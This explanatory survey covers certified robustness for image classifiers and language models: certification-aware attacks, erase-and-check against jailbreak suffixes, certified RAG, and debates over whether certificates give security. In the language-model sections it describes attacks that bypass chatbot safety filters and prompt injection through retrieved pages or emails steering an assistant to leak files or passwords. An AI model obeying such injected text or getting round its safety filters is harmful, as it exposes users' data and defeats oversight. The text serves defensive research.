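For models with randomised smoothing, the attacker needs to know the noise level, see the vote shares and compute gradients. For other certifiers, Cullen and colleagues assume access to the model's gradients, predictions and certificates. They report that the attack finds the smallest adversarial examples 74% more often than comparable attacks and cuts the median size by more than 10%. The table compares it with PGD, the strongest competitor, on smoothed ResNet-18 networks.

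| Dataset and σ | Success rate: certification-aware / PGD | Median ℓ2 size: certification-aware / PGD | Seconds per image: certification-aware / PGD |
|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST, 0.5 | 90% / 91% | 2.02 / 2.17 | 0.34 / 2.04 |
| MNIST, 1.0 | 97% / 99% | 2.23 / 2.62 | 1.22 / 2.03 |
| CIFAR-10, 0.5 | 91% / 92% | 0.83 / 0.92 | 0.53 / 2.17 |
| CIFAR-10, 1.0 | 96% / 99% | 1.26 / 1.46 | 0.86 / 2.15 |
| ImageNet, 0.5 | 63% / 82% | 1.14 / 2.05 | 4.49 / 51.46 |
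| ImageNet, 1.0 | 52% / 91% | 1.43 / 3.42 | 5.21 / 50.49 |

The certification-aware attack and PGD can be compared fairly on MNIST and CIFAR-10, because they succeeded about equally often. On ImageNet, the certification-aware attack's median perturbation was about half the size of PGD's, but the attack failed on many images that PGD could alter successfully. The medians cover only successful attacks, so the certification-aware attack's median leaves out these images, which were probably harder to attack.

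Dividing each alteration by the image's certified radius partly corrects for this difference. On ImageNet at σ = 0.5, the certification-aware attack's alterations were 127% larger than the certified radius, compared with 211% for PGD. The attack therefore seems to find smaller alterations on ImageNet, though its advantage is less than the medians suggest.

Developers can use the same attack to check how tight their certificates are. On CIFAR-10, its alterations were 56% larger than the certified radius. For a typical image with a certified radius of 0.5, the nearest adversarial example would therefore be between 0.5 and 0.78 away.

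Small alterations are less useful against a system that abstains when the certified radius is too small. Moving the altered image back towards the original leaves it close to the decision boundary, where its certified radius is close to zero. Cullen and colleagues count an attack as successful if the radius is above zero, but a system that requires a radius of ε would withhold most of these predictions. To get a prediction from such a system, the attacker would have to stop further from the boundary and accept a larger alteration.

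### Whether to keep certificates secret

Cullen and colleagues advise operators to treat certificates as highly confidential and return only the predicted label. Hiding the radius alone isn't enough, because anyone who knows the vote shares and σ can recalculate it. The attack still outperformed competing attacks when the attacker had only an estimate of σ.

The advice to keep certificates secret conflicts with Kerckhoffs's principle, the rule in cryptography that a system should stay secure even if the attacker knows everything about it except a secret key. A certificate meets that standard within its radius. Every alteration the attack finds lies outside the radius, so publishing the certificate doesn't make it less true. An attacker who has a copy of the model can run the certifier privately, so secrecy doesn't help against the white-box attackers that most certified defences assume.

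Secrecy could still slow attackers who can only send queries. They would have to train a substitute model or find the boundary by trial and error, which takes more time and gives the operator more chances to notice. Cullen and colleagues acknowledge that a determined attacker could do this and leave measuring the benefit of secrecy to future work.

A system that abstains when the certified radius is below ε can't hide its certificates completely, because any answer means the radius is at least ε. An attacker who gets a wrong answer therefore knows that the network's label will stay wrong if they move the input back towards the original by up to ε, although the system may abstain there.

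Secrecy also creates problems for honest users, who need to know whether an answer is certified before they rely on it, and for auditors, who need the radii to check the operator's claims. A sensible compromise is to publish the certification method, the noise level and the certified accuracy on a test set, and to give ordinary users the label and whether it passed the check at ε. The operator can keep exact radii and vote shares for auditors and internal logs. This withholds the most useful information from attackers who can only query the system, but the operator should still choose ε as if attackers had all of it.

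## Certificates for language models

An attacker alters text by adding, deleting or replacing whole tokens, the words and word fragments that a language model processes. The attacker's budget is therefore a number of edits rather than a distance between pixel values. A certifier can't try every possibility, because a vocabulary of 50,000 tokens allows about 10⁹⁴ additions of 20 tokens.

Counting edits is a crude way to measure a change in meaning. Adding "not" to "I would recommend this film" takes one edit and reverses the correct label. Huang, Ohrimenko and colleagues (2025) acknowledge in *AdaptDel* that the number of edits is only a stand-in for whether the meaning is preserved. Attackers also have little reason to keep their edits small. Kumar, Agarwal and colleagues (2023) point out in *Certifying LLM Safety against Adversarial Prompting* that someone trying to get past a chatbot's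 safety rules doesn't need to hide the added text, which can be longer than the request.

### Certifying the reverse edit

If an attacker can only insert tokens, the region of possible alterations isn't symmetric, because undoing an insertion takes a deletion. At run time, the defender receives text that may already be altered, and the certificate has to cover the original, as with rotated images. Zargarbashi and colleagues note that a defender facing insertions must therefore certify against deletions.

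The direction can greatly change the certified length. *AdaptDel* is a form of randomised smoothing that deletes random tokens from each copy of a text and has a classifier vote on the shortened copies. Suppose each token has a 90% chance of deletion, there are two possible labels, and the classifier labels 99% of the copies of an email "spam".

- **The attacker inserts r tokens.** A copy loses all of them with probability 0.9ʳ, and such copies look just like copies of the original. The "spam" share is therefore at least 0.99 × 0.9ʳ, which stays above half for up to 6 insertions.
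- **The attacker deletes r tokens.** A share 0.9ʳ of the original's copies had lost those tokens anyway, and these look just like copies of the altered email. At worst, all the wrong votes come from this group, so their share rises from 1% to 0.01 / 0.9ʳ. This stays below half for up to 37 deletions.

A developer who certifies this email before deployment can promise that 6 insertions won't change its label. An operator who receives an email with the same vote can rule out that as many as 37 insertions changed its label, because the certificate only has to cover deletions. As with images, the attacker may still be able to make the system abstain.

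Huang and colleagues delete a larger share of tokens from longer texts, which usually remain recognisable after losing more. They tested this on reviews, spam and unreliable news, using 1,000 copies to predict a label and 4,000 to certify it. The average certified radius was over 50% larger than with earlier methods. They also report that the median number of texts covered by a certificate grew by up to 30 orders of magnitude. For a text of 200 tokens, that amounts to roughly five more edits, because each further replacement multiplies the number of possible texts by a million or more.

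### Checking every shortened prompt

Many chatbots use a safety filter, a classifier that labels each prompt harmful or safe before the chatbot answers. Kumar and colleagues' method, erase-and-check, protects the filter against added text:

1. Run the filter on the prompt as received.
2. Erase the last token and run the filter again. Repeat until d tokens have gone.
3. Reject the prompt if the filter labels any of these versions harmful.

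If the attacker added up to d tokens at the end of a prompt, one of the versions the system checks is the original prompt. The system therefore rejects the altered prompt whenever the filter would have rejected the original, whatever the attacker added. Checking them all takes up to d + 1 runs of the filter. To cover a block of text inserted anywhere, the system has to try erasing every possible block of up to d tokens. To cover scattered tokens, it has to try erasing every possible set of up to d tokens.

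The table shows how quickly the work grows. The last three columns give results for DistilBERT, a small language model that Kumar and colleagues trained as a filter.

| Where the attacker adds tokens | Filter runs for a 20-token prompt, d = 6 | Largest d tested | Safe prompts rejected | Seconds per prompt |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| At the end | 7 | 30 | Under 2% | Under 0.3 |
| In one block anywhere | 106 | 30 | 1.7% | 0.30 |
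| Scattered anywhere | 60,460 | 6 | 0.8% | 28.11 |

The certified detection rate equals the filter's ordinary detection rate on unaltered harmful prompts. This was 92% for a filter that used the language model Llama 2 and 100% for one that used DistilBERT. The DistilBERT figure comes from only 120 prompts, so the true rate is at least 97.5% with 95% confidence. Unlike certified accuracy on images, the rate doesn't fall as the budget grows, but a larger budget requires more computation and causes more false alarms.

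The false alarm rates of 1.7% and 0.8% are less certain because they represent only two prompts and one prompt out of 120. For inserted blocks, the running time hardly rose between d = 10 and d = 30, which suggests that most of the test prompts were too short to contain longer blocks. A long safe prompt has many more shortened versions, and misclassifying any one of them causes a false alarm. With Llama 2, the false alarm rate was about 3% for additions of up to 20 tokens at the end, but accuracy on safe prompts fell significantly once inserted blocks could exceed 12 tokens.

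Kumar and colleagues also tried checking a random 30% of the versions. This detected over 90% of the prompts altered by one known attack and took under 0.03 seconds, but it has no guarantee because it can skip the version with the adversarial text erased.

With a deterministic filter, erase-and-check also gives a per-input guarantee. If the system accepts a prompt, no one could have made it by adding up to d tokens to a prompt that the filter rejects. This guarantee covers only the filter's classification, not the chatbot's reply, and it doesn't help if the filter fails to recognise the original request as harmful.

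The guarantee also doesn't cover safe prompts, so an attacker may be able to get one rejected. Kumar and colleagues consider this unimportant because users don't want their own requests refused. This matters more when a third party supplies part of the text and could use it to block an honest user's request.

### Shorter certificates when tokens can be replaced

Certificates that allow replaced tokens cover far fewer edits. In *Towards the Worst-case Robustness of Large Language Models*, Chen, Wei and colleagues (2025) certified safety detectors that take a vote over randomly altered copies of a prompt. A detector based on GPT-4o had an average certified radius of 2.02 replaced tokens. When the attacker could change only the end of the prompt, a detector based on Llama-3-8B reached 6.41.

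Randomised defences look much stronger when they are tested with attacks. Chen and colleagues attacked three language models with suffixes of 20 tokens. The models refused at most 2% of the harmful requests with non-randomised defences, and 62% to 88% with randomised ones. Chen and colleagues expect the true refusal rates for randomised defences to be much lower, because 20 tokens are enough to change what a request appears to ask for, and randomness can stop an attack from finding the additions that work. The certificates cover too few tokens to confirm this or rule it out.

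Kezins, Ekka and colleagues (2026) argue in *Beyond Red-Teaming* that nobody has found a usable definition of "nearby" for text that reflects its meaning. They instead examined the list of numbers that a safety filter computes just before its final decision. They drew boxes around the lists produced by 10,000 toxic texts and calculated the lowest toxicity score anywhere in each box. For all three filters they trained, every configuration of boxes contained points that the filter would label safe.

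This doesn't prove that a toxic text can get past the filters, because there may be no text that produces those points. Even a successful proof would not have covered every toxic text. For the largest filter, a single box contained only 23% of the toxic texts held back for testing.

### Certified answers from retrieved documents

Some chatbots search the web or a database and pass the retrieved passages to a language model, a design called retrieval-augmented generation. An attacker who controls one web page can fill it with false statements or with instructions to the model (prompt injection). Here the natural measure of the attacker's budget is the number of malicious passages, whatever their length or content.

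Xiang, Wu and colleagues (2024), in *Certifiably Robust RAG against Retrieval Corruption*, limit each passage's influence by having the model answer the question from each passage alone. For multiple-choice questions, the system returns the most common answer. Suppose it retrieves ten passages and the attacker can insert one, which pushes out the lowest-ranked. If six of the remaining nine passages lead to answer A and three to answer B, the malicious passage can raise B to only four votes, so the answer stays A.

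For short written answers, a simple vote would treat "Everest" and "Mount Everest" as different. The system instead counts the keywords in the ten answers, keeps the common ones, and asks the model to answer again from those alone. Suppose it keeps keywords that appear in at least two answers. To certify a question, the developer sorts the keywords from the nine honest answers:

- "Everest" appears in seven answers, so it always stays.
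- "Nepal" appears in one, so the attacker can decide whether it stays.
- "Fuji" appears in none, so the attacker can't raise its count above one and it never stays.

The developer then runs the model on every combination the attacker could cause and checks that every answer is correct. Fifteen undecided keywords give 32,768 combinations, and the certifier stops if there are more. The deployed system needs only 11 model calls. It took only 1.6 to 3.7 times as long as an ordinary system because most calls process a single passage.

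With one malicious passage in ten, certified accuracy was 69% to 71% on multiple-choice questions and 26% to 38% on short answers, depending on the model, the dataset and the method of combining answers. Each figure comes from only 100 questions, so its 95% lower confidence bound, by Hoeffding's inequality, is about 12 points lower. In the test with 38% certified accuracy, the system answered 72% of questions correctly under each of two published attacks, while an undefended system answered 5% and 16% correctly. With five malicious passages in ten, certified accuracy was zero.

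These are population guarantees, since the certifier needs honest passages and the correct answer. A run-time check would be possible for multiple-choice questions, but it would certify only that the answer was stable. The leading answer would need to be more than two votes ahead, because the operator would have to allow for removing one malicious vote and restoring the honest vote it displaced.

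Guarantees about longer text are weaker. For short biographies, Xiang and colleagues certified a minimum for the score another language model would give the text. The certified scores were between 39 and 51 out of 100, and some were estimates from a random sample of the possible biographies, which could miss the worst one. Even a high score would not show that the text was true or harmless.

*Towards Poisoning Robustness Certification for Natural Language Generation* (2026) extends certificates to generated text and to an AI agent's use of software tools. These certificates cover tampering with the training data, not altered prompts.

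### Proofs that depend on how a model behaves

The guarantees for erase-and-check and for isolated passages assume a limit on what the attacker changes. Several recent proofs also assume that some model will react to the attack in a particular way, and this assumption is much harder to justify.

In *ReliabilityRAG*, Shen, Imana and colleagues (2025) use a second model to look for contradictions between the answers from different documents, then keep the largest set of documents whose answers agree. They prove that this set is very likely to contain no malicious documents if the number of retrieved documents is large, at most a fifth of them are malicious, and the second model rarely makes mistakes.

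With 20 documents, four of them malicious, the theorem requires the second model to wrongly report a contradiction in fewer than about 3% of pairs of honest answers. It also limits how often the model can miss a contradiction between an honest and a malicious answer. The model that Shen and colleagues chose is about 91% accurate on a standard test and 70% on a deliberately difficult one. These tests don't measure the same errors as the theorem's limits, but they suggest that the limits are hard to meet. The second model is also a neural network, so an attacker could write a document designed to mislead it.

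The theorem in *RAGSentinel* (Quan, Gao and colleagues, 2026) relies on a similar assumption. The defence filters out documents that affect a separate model's internal signals differently from the majority. The proof requires malicious documents to be a minority and to be clearly separated from honest ones in those signals, but Quan and colleagues acknowledge that some false documents will not be clearly separated.

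*Towards Realistic Guarantees* (2025) examines SmoothLLM, a defence that combines a chatbot's responses to randomly altered copies of a prompt. SmoothLLM's original certificate was valid only if an attack always failed once a certain number of characters had changed, which is rarely true in practice. The paper's replacement requires only that the attack usually fails, with a probability estimated from known attacks. This assumption is more realistic, but a new attack could behave differently, so the guarantee is partly empirical.

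### Empirical defences against adaptive attackers

Most defences for language models have no proof, and their record resembles that of early image defences. *The Attacker Moves Second* (Nasr, Carlini and colleagues, 2025) tested 12 published defences with attacks adapted to each one. The attacks succeeded more than 90% of the time against most of the defences, although most of the original papers had reported attack success rates near zero. Nasr and colleagues attribute the difference to original evaluations that reused old attacks or gave the attacker too little computation.

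Allowing more attempts also raises the attackers' success rate. Jain, Hartmann and Li (2026), in *Adaptive Adversaries*, had language models attack Claude Opus 4.6, GPT-5.4 and Gemini 2.5 Pro in 21 simulated tasks. Attackers succeeded on the first attempt in at most 1% of trials and within 15 attempts in 7.9% to 16.8%, depending on the defending model. The success rate was still rising when the trials stopped.

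### Restricting what untrusted text can cause

A developer can also limit the damage from an injected instruction without proving anything about the model's output. Suppose an assistant reads a user's email, and the surrounding program lets it send messages only to addresses the user has typed. An injected instruction may cause the model to try to send a file to the attacker, but the program will block the message. The restriction works however long or cleverly written the malicious email is, and it requires no extra model calls.

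The restriction has to be in the program, not in the prompt. Jain and colleagues added a paragraph telling the models to trust the main task over later text that contradicted it. Successful attacks fell from 110 to 70 out of 270 across six tasks, but in a task where the model had to protect a password, they stayed at 18 out of 45. If the program never gave the model the password, no prompt could make the model reveal it.

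Design restrictions and certificates protect different things. The email program doesn't stop a malicious message from making the assistant's summary false, whereas a certificate could show that a short answer would stay the same. But that certificate wouldn't limit what the assistant could do with its tools. Restrictions also make a system less useful, since the assistant can't reply to a new customer until the user types the address. They cover only some actions, so an attacker could still influence the content of a message to an approved address.

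## Whether certified robustness amounts to security

A certificate guarantees that no change within its budget will alter a prediction, so it makes a system more secure only if attackers would otherwise have made such changes. Researchers disagree about how often attackers would do this. Most documented attacks on deployed systems involve much larger changes, such as wigs, masks and cropped images, which ℓp certificates don't cover.

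### The case for certifying small changes

Mangal and colleagues argue that models in security-critical uses need at least ℓp robustness, without claiming that it is enough. An attacker who can alter a picture in any way that keeps its meaning can also alter it imperceptibly, so a model that fails against imperceptible changes can't be secure against that attacker.

Mangal and colleagues also treat adversarial examples as a sign that a model has learned the wrong thing. Suppose a model labels a photograph of a cat "dog" because the photograph contains a tennis ball, which often appears with dogs in the training data. The model may be right most of the time, but it isn't using the features that make an animal a dog. A model whose answer depends on an invisible pattern of pixel changes has a similar flaw. Mangal and colleagues doubt that larger models and datasets will remove it, because natural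 images rarely contain such patterns.

Certified defences often use ℓp norms because a proof needs an exact definition of the permitted changes, and nobody has one for "looks the same to a person". A developer could train a second model to judge whether two images look alike, but an attacker could fool both models at once, which would make the certificate unsound.

This is a good argument for exact definitions, but not for ℓp norms in particular. Limits on rotation angle, patch size and the number of malicious passages can also be specified exactly, and certifiers exist for all three.

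Mangal and colleagues also argue that only a proof can end the cycle in which researchers publish defences and others break them. This is true within the budget, but a similar cycle can continue outside it, because attackers can switch to a kind of change that the certificate doesn't cover and developers then have to certify against that as well.

### The case against calling it a guarantee

In *Position*, Andrew Cullen and three co-authors argue that certified robustness doesn't yet make models secure. They state in Theorem 1 that a certificate can belong to a right or a wrong prediction, so an operator can't tell from its existence whether someone attacked the input. They add that attackers can use certificates to guide their search. They conclude that only a missing certificate gives an operator reliable information to act on, although ordinary inputs often fail certification too.

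*Position* also objects to the words "certified" and "guaranteed", because people who hear them may expect protection against every attack and neglect other precautions. It calls this "security theater" and compares it to privacy guarantees that companies use mainly as advertising. In a small organisation, recording certificates might be enough to satisfy an auditor.

The size of a certified radius can also mislead, because what counts as large depends on how far apart the images in the dataset are. All the images in one dataset might lie within 2 of each other, while even the closest two in another might be further apart than that.

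One reply is that partial protection is better than none. *Position* accepts this but predicts that false confidence will often cancel out the benefit. This prediction is about how people behave, so the mathematics of certification can't settle it.

### How both theorems can be true

According to Theorem 5.4 of Mangal and colleagues, if a system with a run-time check returns an answer, the input is not an adversarial example. The proof assumes that the attacker moved the input by at most ε in the certified norm. Theorem 1 allows any change, so the two theorems do not contradict each other.

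Suppose a system receives an image and certifies the label "gibbon" at an ℓ2 radius of 0.5. The image could have one of four histories:

- Nobody altered it.
- An attacker moved it by 0.3, and the model also labels the original "gibbon".
- An attacker moved it by 4, and the model labels the original "panda".
- An attacker moved it by 0.3, and the model labels the original "panda".

The certificate rules out only the last history. Theorem 5.4 also rules out the third, because it assumes that no attacker moves an image by more than 0.5. Theorem 1 doesn't rule out the third, which the operator can't distinguish from the first two.

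The theorems also describe different things. In the second history, someone attacked the image, but the result isn't an adversarial example because the label stayed the same. *Position* agrees that the prediction can't change if the attacker keeps to the certified budget, so the remaining disagreement is about how attackers behave.

Suppose 1,000 altered images each change a model's prediction, and 300 of the alterations are within the budget. A run-time check is certain to stop those 300. It will also stop any of the other 700 that fail certification, but an attacker who knows about the check can design images outside the budget that pass it. The guaranteed benefit therefore depends on how many real attacks fall within the budget.

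### Whether attackers need small changes

In *Motivating the Rules of the Game for Adversarial Example Research*, Gilmer, Adams and colleagues (2018) argue that most research on defences studies the wrong attacker. They count any input designed to cause a mistake as an adversarial example, even if the attacker made it from scratch. They group attackers by what an attacker's input has to preserve, and look for a realistic example of each group.

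| What the attacker has to preserve | Example | Fit with a small ℓp budget |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing | Unlocking a stolen phone that uses face recognition | Poor, because there is no original image to stay close to |
| A payload or type of content | Spam, or malware that still has to run | Poor, because the attacker can rewrite everything else |
| An unsuspicious appearance | A banned person in disguise walking past a camera | Poor, because any normal-looking face will do |
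| The content of a particular input | Illegally streaming a boxing match past a copyright filter | Poor, because viewers tolerate cropping and added borders |
| An appearance indistinguishable from a particular input | No compelling example found | Closest |

The most common example researchers use to justify small budgets is an attacker who makes tiny changes to a stop sign so that a self-driving car misreads it. Gilmer and colleagues point out that knocking the sign over is easier, requires no knowledge of machine learning and works from every viewing angle. The car must handle missing signs anyway, as well as pedestrians whose shirts have road signs printed on them. Gilmer and colleagues therefore question the value of a classifier that resists tiny changes but reads ordinary signs less accurately.

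Face recognition at a guarded entrance raises the same problem. Specially patterned glasses might fool the camera, but an attacker would prefer a good disguise that also fools the guard.

Even when an attacker wants to avoid notice, ℓp distance is a poor measure of what people see. Shifting a photograph sideways by one pixel is hard to notice, but for most photographs it is a large change in any ℓp norm.

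ℓp robustness may still be a minimum requirement, because a complete defence would have to cover small changes too. But fixing one weakness adds little security while an easier attack remains available.

### How much an ℓp certificate covers

An attacker may also work in a different norm from the certifier. *Position* gives a formula for converting between them. If a certificate has radius r in the ℓp norm and the input contains d numbers, the radius it guarantees in another norm, ℓq, is

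r × min( 1, d^(1/q − 1/p) )

where 1/q is 0 for the ℓ∞ norm. Converting from ℓ2 to ℓ∞ therefore means dividing by √d. For a 224 × 224 colour image, √d is about 388, so an ℓ2 radius of 1.0 guarantees an ℓ∞ radius of only about 0.66/255, less than one brightness step.

Converting from ℓ∞ to ℓ2 also loses coverage. The formula leaves the radius unchanged, so an ℓ∞ certificate at 4/255 guarantees an ℓ2 radius of only 0.016. This is because an attacker can put the whole change into one pixel value, where five brightness steps already exceed the ℓ∞ budget.

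The next table gives the approximate ℓ2 sizes of some simple changes to a 224 × 224 colour image. The largest radii that Cohen and colleagues certified on ImageNet were about 3.

| Change | ℓ2 size |
|---|---|
| Every number by one brightness step | 1.5 |
| One pixel from black to white | 1.7 |
| Every number within a pair of eyeglass frames (6.5% of the image) by a quarter of the brightness range | 25 |
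| The whole image by a tenth of the brightness range | 39 |

Only tests can show how certified models handle changes outside the certified radius.

### Glasses, stickers and bad weather

Wu, Tong and Vorobeychik (2019), in *Defending Against Physically Realizable Attacks on Image Classification*, tested whether defences built for ℓp changes also stop attacks that someone could carry out on real objects. They trained networks to recognise ten people and defended the networks with randomised smoothing. One attack made ℓ2 changes of size 1 to the whole image. The other put an adversarial pattern on a pair of eyeglass frames on each face.

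The smoothed networks classified 92% to 96% of the images from the ℓ2 attack correctly, depending on the noise level, compared with 71% for an undefended network. But their accuracy against the glasses was below 20% even when the attack was fairly weak, and often close to zero when it was strong. Adversarial training for ℓ∞ changes did better against the glasses but still left accuracy below 40% when the attack was strong.

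Smoothing was more accurate when the attacker added stickers to stop signs, at slightly above 60%. That test used only 40 signs, all of which an undefended network had classified correctly before the attack. Adversarial patches on faces defeated both kinds of defence when they covered 10% or more of the image.

These figures are accuracies under attack, not certified accuracies. Wu and colleagues also edited digital images instead of printing glasses and stickers, which makes the attacker's task easier, so physical attacks would probably succeed less often. But the large contrast between the two face attacks suggests that a model can be highly robust to ℓ2 changes and still have almost no robustness to a realistic attack.

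Wu and colleagues then trained networks on images with an adversarial rectangle covering part of each. These networks classified more than 90% of the stickered stop signs correctly and remained highly robust when a patch covered a fifth of a face. The rectangles differed in shape from the glasses and stickers, but they also covered one part of the image completely, which was the important feature. Matching the defence to the kind of change mattered more here than having a certificate for the wrong kind. PatchCleanser, described earlier, is designed for patches and also provides a certificate against them.

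ℓp defences don't always transfer badly. Wu and colleagues cite 2019 work by Tong and colleagues, who found that training against ℓp changes could protect malware classifiers from realistic evasion.

Models can also be certified against larger, more natural changes. In *TSS*, Li and colleagues certified ImageNet models against brightness changes of up to 40%, which can move an image an ℓ2 distance of about 155, far beyond any ℓ2 certificate. Certified accuracy was 70.0%, whereas attacks using the same changes cut an undefended model's accuracy to 18.4%.

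Li and colleagues also tested whether this protection extends to changes they hadn't certified. They took models trained to resist a combination of blur, brightness, contrast and shifts, and ran them on badly corrupted images, including ones with fog, snow and frost. They compared these models with ones trained using AugMix, which alters training images in varied ways but provides no certificate.

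| Accuracy on corrupted images | Undefended | AugMix | Certified against image transformations |
|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | 53.9% | 65.6% | 67.4% |
| ImageNet | 18.3% | 25.7% | 21.9% |

The certified models beat the undefended ones on both datasets, but AugMix did better on ImageNet. The test was also easier because its corruptions include blur and changes in brightness and contrast, which the models had trained for. The results give no reason to expect the same benefit from ℓ2 certificates, whose radii shrank sharply on corrupted images in tests by Sun and colleagues.

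### What attackers of deployed systems do

The US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST, 2025) describes several real attacks in its taxonomy of adversarial machine learning. In the second half of 2020, the identity-checking company ID.me found more than 80,000 attempts to fool the face checks it ran for state agencies. People fraudulently claiming unemployment benefits wore masks, used deepfakes or held up pictures of someone else. According to federal prosecutors, a New Jersey man later used wigs to get fake driving licences past ID.me as part of a $2.5 million fraud.

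An ℓp certificate would not have helped against these attacks, because showing the camera a video of another person isn't a small change to an image of the attacker's own face. The system may correctly recognise the person in the video and still let the attacker in.

For *Real Attackers Don't Compute Gradients* (2023), Apruzzese, Anderson and colleagues searched the AI Incident Database, a public collection of reported AI failures, and found no incident caused by adversarial examples. They then studied phishing pages that a commercial detector had marked as uncertain. There were about 9,000 such pages in July 2022 according to their slides, but 4,600 in total according to NIST. Most were unlike anything in the detector's training data. NIST reports that the researchers identified 100 adversarial examples, made with simple tricks such as cropping, masking and blurring images.

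This evidence has an important gap because the researchers looked only at pages the detector was unsure about. A carefully optimised attack would aim to make the detector confident that a page is safe, so a successful one wouldn't appear in the sample. Incident databases have a similar problem, because victims can't report an attack that nobody noticed. Apruzzese and colleagues acknowledge that they can't yet prove the claim in their title.

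The design of deployed systems might also make simple attacks more attractive. Facebook's spam detection, for example, has several layers that combine machine learning with other methods. The first layers block large-scale attacks, including attempts to learn about the system by sending many queries. The system also delays its response, which makes it harder for a spammer to work out what triggered a block. A spammer has to get past every layer, so fooling one model is not enough.

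An attack takes people's time as well as queries. In a 2021 contest to evade phishing detectors, the winning team used 320 queries but was the last to submit. The third-place team used 608 queries and submitted first. Both teams relied on their knowledge of phishing. A real attacker might well prefer the third-place team's faster method.

*A No-Defense Defense Against Gradient-Based Adversarial Attacks on ML-NIDS* (2026) repeats the claim for network intrusion detectors, citing Apruzzese and colleagues. It adds that attackers usually can't see a detector's gradients or send it queries, and that they can't freely alter the features of network traffic. These are good reasons to expect few gradient attacks on intrusion detectors, but they are weaker for models that attackers can download or query.

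Attackers also don't need gradients to optimise an attack. *Evaluating the Robustness of a Production Malware Detection System* (2025) suggests that they could make random changes to a file, keep the best result and repeat. A certificate would stop this attack as surely as a gradient-based one if the final change were within the budget, so the size and kind of change matter more for judging certificates than the method used to find it.

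AI agents have also made optimised attacks much easier to carry out since 2022. This makes such attacks more likely in practice, but it doesn't give attackers a reason to keep their changes small.

*You Don't Need Robust Machine Learning to Manage Adversarial Attack Risks* (2023) reviews published cases of supposedly real-world attacks, many of which researchers had carried out without malice. It finds robust models most useful when thieves have already stolen data that gives them access to the model, or when the developer ships the model to users, who can take the software apart and study it. A malware detector installed on customers' computers is exposed in this second way. Certification is worth considering in both situations, provided that the certificate covers changes a malware author would make.

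### Adoption and standards

Certified defences are still mainly a research subject. Mangal and colleagues, who favour them, acknowledged in 2023 that few practitioners had adopted them. *Position* said in 2025 that research projects on certification were still far from ready for deployment. *Security and Machine Learning in the Real World* (2020), which studied deployed systems with millions of users, concluded that algorithmic defences in general had done little for security because real deployments often violate their assumptions.

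*Position* recommends shared, open code that outsiders can audit, modelled on OpenDP, a software project for privacy guarantees. It also calls for fairer comparisons. An annual competition already tests neural-network verifiers on common problems and hardware, but it covers bound propagation and related methods but not randomised smoothing or Lipschitz networks. A company choosing among the three approaches therefore has little independent evidence about their relative costs.

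NIST names adversarial training, randomised smoothing and formal verification as three kinds of defence that have held up against evasion. Adversarial training provides no certificate, so NIST doesn't treat a proof as essential. But it wants developers to try to break their own defences, and to report accuracy and robustness together so that any trade-off between them is visible.

NIST sees potential in formal verification for high-risk uses but says it is limited by its cost, difficulty scaling and narrow range of supported operations. It cites avionics and cryptography, where formal methods have a long history but their high cost has prevented wide adoption, and engineers use them mainly where regulations require it. If formal verification of neural networks follows the same pattern, better certifiers alone may not lead many companies to adopt it.

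### Evidence that would change the answer

The case for ℓp certificates would be much stronger if investigators found real attacks that stayed within a practical perturbation budget. A company could look for such attacks by sampling inputs that its model confidently accepted and victims later reported as fraudulent. This would avoid the gap in the phishing study. If the company could recover the original inputs, it could also measure how much the attacker had changed each one.

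Suppose it examined 1,000 successful attacks and found 20 within the budget. A certificate would have guaranteed protection against at most 2% of them, and perhaps a smaller share of future attacks, because some attackers would switch to larger changes. If 600 were within the budget, Gilmer and colleagues' objection would be much weaker for that system.

ℓp certification could also prove useful if it made models resist other attacks. A fair test would compare certified and uncertified models with the same accuracy on unaltered images, using patches, disguises and corruptions that neither had trained for. Wu and colleagues' results with glasses are evidence against such a benefit, but they come from small networks built in 2019.

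Researchers could test the warning about false confidence by giving two groups of operators the same system, describing it as "certified" to only one group, and comparing which other safeguards each group kept. If the groups behaved alike, the main objection to the word "certified" would be much weaker. If the "certified" group dropped safeguards that had been stopping real attacks, a valid certificate could leave the whole system less secure.
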